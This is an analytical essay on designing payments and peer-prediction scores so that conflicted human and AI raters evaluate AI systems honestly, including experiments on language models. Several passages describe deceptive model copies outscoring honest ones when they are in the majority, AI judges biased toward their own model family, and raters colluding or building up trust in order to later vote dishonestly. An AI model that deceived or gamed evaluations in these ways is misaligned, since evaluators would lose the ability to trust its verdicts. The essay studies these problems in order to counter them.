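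The *adaptive-payment mechanism* is an approximate solution that concentrates payments where a change in the report most affects the decision. It still requires the decision to change gradually with the report. Suppose A's chance of coming first rises from 0 to 1 as the reported probability goes from 40% to 60%. The mechanism then makes the payment respond six times as strongly to a small lie within that range as outside it. Even so, with the same $10 stake and $1,000 budget, a rater who believes the probability is 50% reports 55%, and A comes first 75% of the time instead of 50%. The error grows with the square of the slope, so protecting a steeper ranking rule costs far more.

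Adding recommenders also helps. When the decision depends on the average report of n recommenders, the smallest error that a mechanism can guarantee is roughly proportional to

(total stake ÷ budget) × slope² ÷ n

The division by n assumes that the *total* stake stays fixed as recommenders are added. If every new recommender brings an equally large stake, as ten more employees of A's lab would, the total grows with n and the advantage disappears. Ten neutral raters would help because they add nothing to the total.

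Wüthrich and colleagues get a better result when the stake comes from a bribe, because a briber has to pay for influence, while a recommender's own shares cost nobody anything further. In the gradual version of the ranking example, suppose A has an even chance of coming first and its lab promises the rater a bonus if it does. The lab would have to pay that bonus even in the half of cases where A would have won anyway. Under the adaptive payments, if the designer's budget is at least 50 times what first place is worth to the lab, no bonus is worth the lab's money and the rater reports honestly. A designer who can afford that might exclude raters who own shares and rely on the payments to deter bonuses.

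Their results apply only when the designer eventually observes an outcome. They knew of no peer-prediction model that included competing incentives, so the dollar figures above for bonus-penalty payments are rough estimates.

### Payments can mislead honest raters

Even people with no stake don't always respond to payments for accuracy as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson tested a widely used payment rule that should make honest reporting best even for people who dislike risk. Participants had to report a probability they already knew, but when the experimenters gave them clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of the reports were wrong. A designer should test the instructions on neutral raters before relying on the payments to restrain conflicted ones.

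Paying raters for accuracy can also give them a stake. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers an expert who predicts the outcome of each of several actions before a decision maker chooses one. The expert earns more when the outcome is easy to predict, and so has a reason to steer the decision towards a predictable action. A rater paid to forecast how well the chosen AI system will perform might likewise recommend a mediocre but consistent system. Hudson shows that making several experts compete for a fixed sum removes this incentive.

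### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers have gone further with language models, for which a payment is a number that an evaluator can calculate or use in training. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores models that answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read is scored by the increase in log probability. A good answer should help the expert predict what others will say, including their likely mistakes.

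Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and withheld the known answers, using them only to check the results. In the training experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then on 120,000 pairs of answers to make it prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. The second stage restored most of the accuracy lost in the first. The expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, yet training on its scores worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion.

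The scores can also be used to rank models directly. Larger Llama-3.1 models generally scored higher, in the order 405 billion, 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.80 in mathematics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, the kinds of question that most often need raters.

A stronger expert can make the results worse. Qiu and colleagues measured how well different methods predicted whether individual answers by models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters were correct:

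| Parameters in the expert or judge | Correlation for peer prediction | Correlation for an ordinary AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but this doesn't explain why some are negative. They suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer distorts its prediction more. They recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, which brings back some of the need for trusted answers.

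In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar score to train three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The models answer a maths problem in turn, and the last one receives all the earlier answers. Its answer serves as the reference for the rest. After five rounds of training, average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems.

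The score here sets the size of a training update and doesn't reward honesty. As Feng and colleagues write the formula, a model trains hardest on whichever of its own answers are least useful for predicting the reference, and it isn't obvious why that should correct those answers. They report that ordinary self-training doesn't explain the gains.

Both experiments score models on their answers. An evaluator could apply the same calculation to AI judges' verdicts, but neither experiment tested judges that gained when a particular system won.

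### Does a reward mean anything to an AI judge?

Paying an AI judge for accuracy usually has no effect outside training. Qiu and colleagues say their incentives apply in two situations, when a developer trains the model on the scores or when the model reasons about how to maximise its scores while it answers. Neither applies to a judge with fixed weights that only reads two outputs and gives a verdict, so crediting it with $20 after each correct verdict does not change its next one.

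An evaluator could describe the reward in the prompt, and a model judge that reasons before answering might take it into account. The reward would then act as an instruction, so its effect would depend on how the model follows instructions. Raising the promised amount from $20 to $2,000 might not have the same effect as it would on a contractor. If the model's best estimate of quality is biased toward outputs from its own family, it may also predict that its biased verdict will earn the reward.

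For a judge with fixed weights, a peer-prediction score is therefore a measurement that the evaluator can use to choose judges or decide how much each one counts, even if the judge doesn't respond to the score. Training the judge on the score can turn it into an incentive, but an outside evaluator can usually do this only with an open-weight model. The labs that control closed models have a stake in the ranking themselves.

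### When the other raters share the bias

Whether peer prediction rewards honesty depends on the raters the designer compares each report against. In the earlier example with three outputs, suppose the third rater works for A's lab and always says "A over C". If the first rater thinks B is better than A, saying so now earns −0.84 on average, while reporting "A over B" earns 0.84, so the payment rewards favouring A instead of honesty.

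If all three raters work for A's lab, they can earn even more by agreeing to always put A first. The two who compare A with another output each earn 1 on average, instead of 0.32, and the one who compares B with C earns nothing either way. None of them gains by breaking the agreement. The guarantee for bonus-penalty payments doesn't rule out this equilibrium, because it covers only strategies that treat all outputs alike.

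The designer can avoid this by scoring each report only against reports from raters who are neutral about the pairs they compare. The three-lab panel allows this if no rater has an enemy and each rater compares only the other two labs' systems. The bonus-penalty formula then pays each rater based on the other two reports. Raters from different labs could still collude, but occasional checks against trusted answers would help deter that.

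In Qiu and colleagues' experiments with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest copies scored higher than deceptive ones when only one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. Results were better with a much smaller expert, although they were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive.

Raters can also share errors without colluding. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) treats its AI judges' reports as independent given the truth because each judge runs separately. That prevents copying, but two models trained on similar text can still favor the same false answer. Peer prediction would count their shared mistake as evidence of quality.

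*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which human workers copy answers from a chatbot. Ordinary peer prediction rewards the copied answers because they agree with one another. To prevent this, the organiser also gets answers from a chatbot. A worker then earns a bonus when their answer matches a colleague's on the same question, and pays a penalty when it matches the colleague's answer to a different question that the chatbot answered the same way. Copying makes both kinds of match about equally likely, so it earns close to nothing. Workers still earn money when they agree more than the chatbot's answers would explain.

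This method worked best against workers who copied or guessed on some questions, in tests on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. Catching people who mix their own judgment with the chatbot's in cleverer ways may require many trusted answers. A designer could try the same approach when raters share a bias towards A, replacing the chatbot's answers with the verdicts of a judge known to favour A. Raters would then also lose credit for agreeing with that judge when it is right.

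### Giving accurate raters more weight

A designer without much money can reward accuracy by giving more weight to the votes of raters who have been accurate. If raters make independent errors, the best weight for a rater's vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the rater chooses the better output. This is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so the first rater's vote counts more than five times as much.

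*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) develops such an approach for workers who compare language models' answers over many rounds. It defines a weighting rule as truthful if honest feedback gives a worker more influence or payment over the whole period than misreporting does. It also requires the average loss per round from imperfect weighting to shrink towards zero.

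That definition suits workers who want their opinions to count in general. An affiliated rater may care about influence only when its own system is at stake. A's rater can judge B against C honestly for months, build up a large weight and then use it to vote dishonestly for A. The larger weight makes lying more valuable because it raises d. Near the end of the evaluation, the rater also has little future influence left to lose.

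Keeping a separate weight for a rater's votes on comparisons that involve the rater's own system would limit this tactic. The designer would need trusted answers for some of those comparisons, since scoring raters on agreement with colleagues would reward shared favouritism. The designer would also have to cap the weight of any single vote, because a rater can still lie only on the comparison that matters most.
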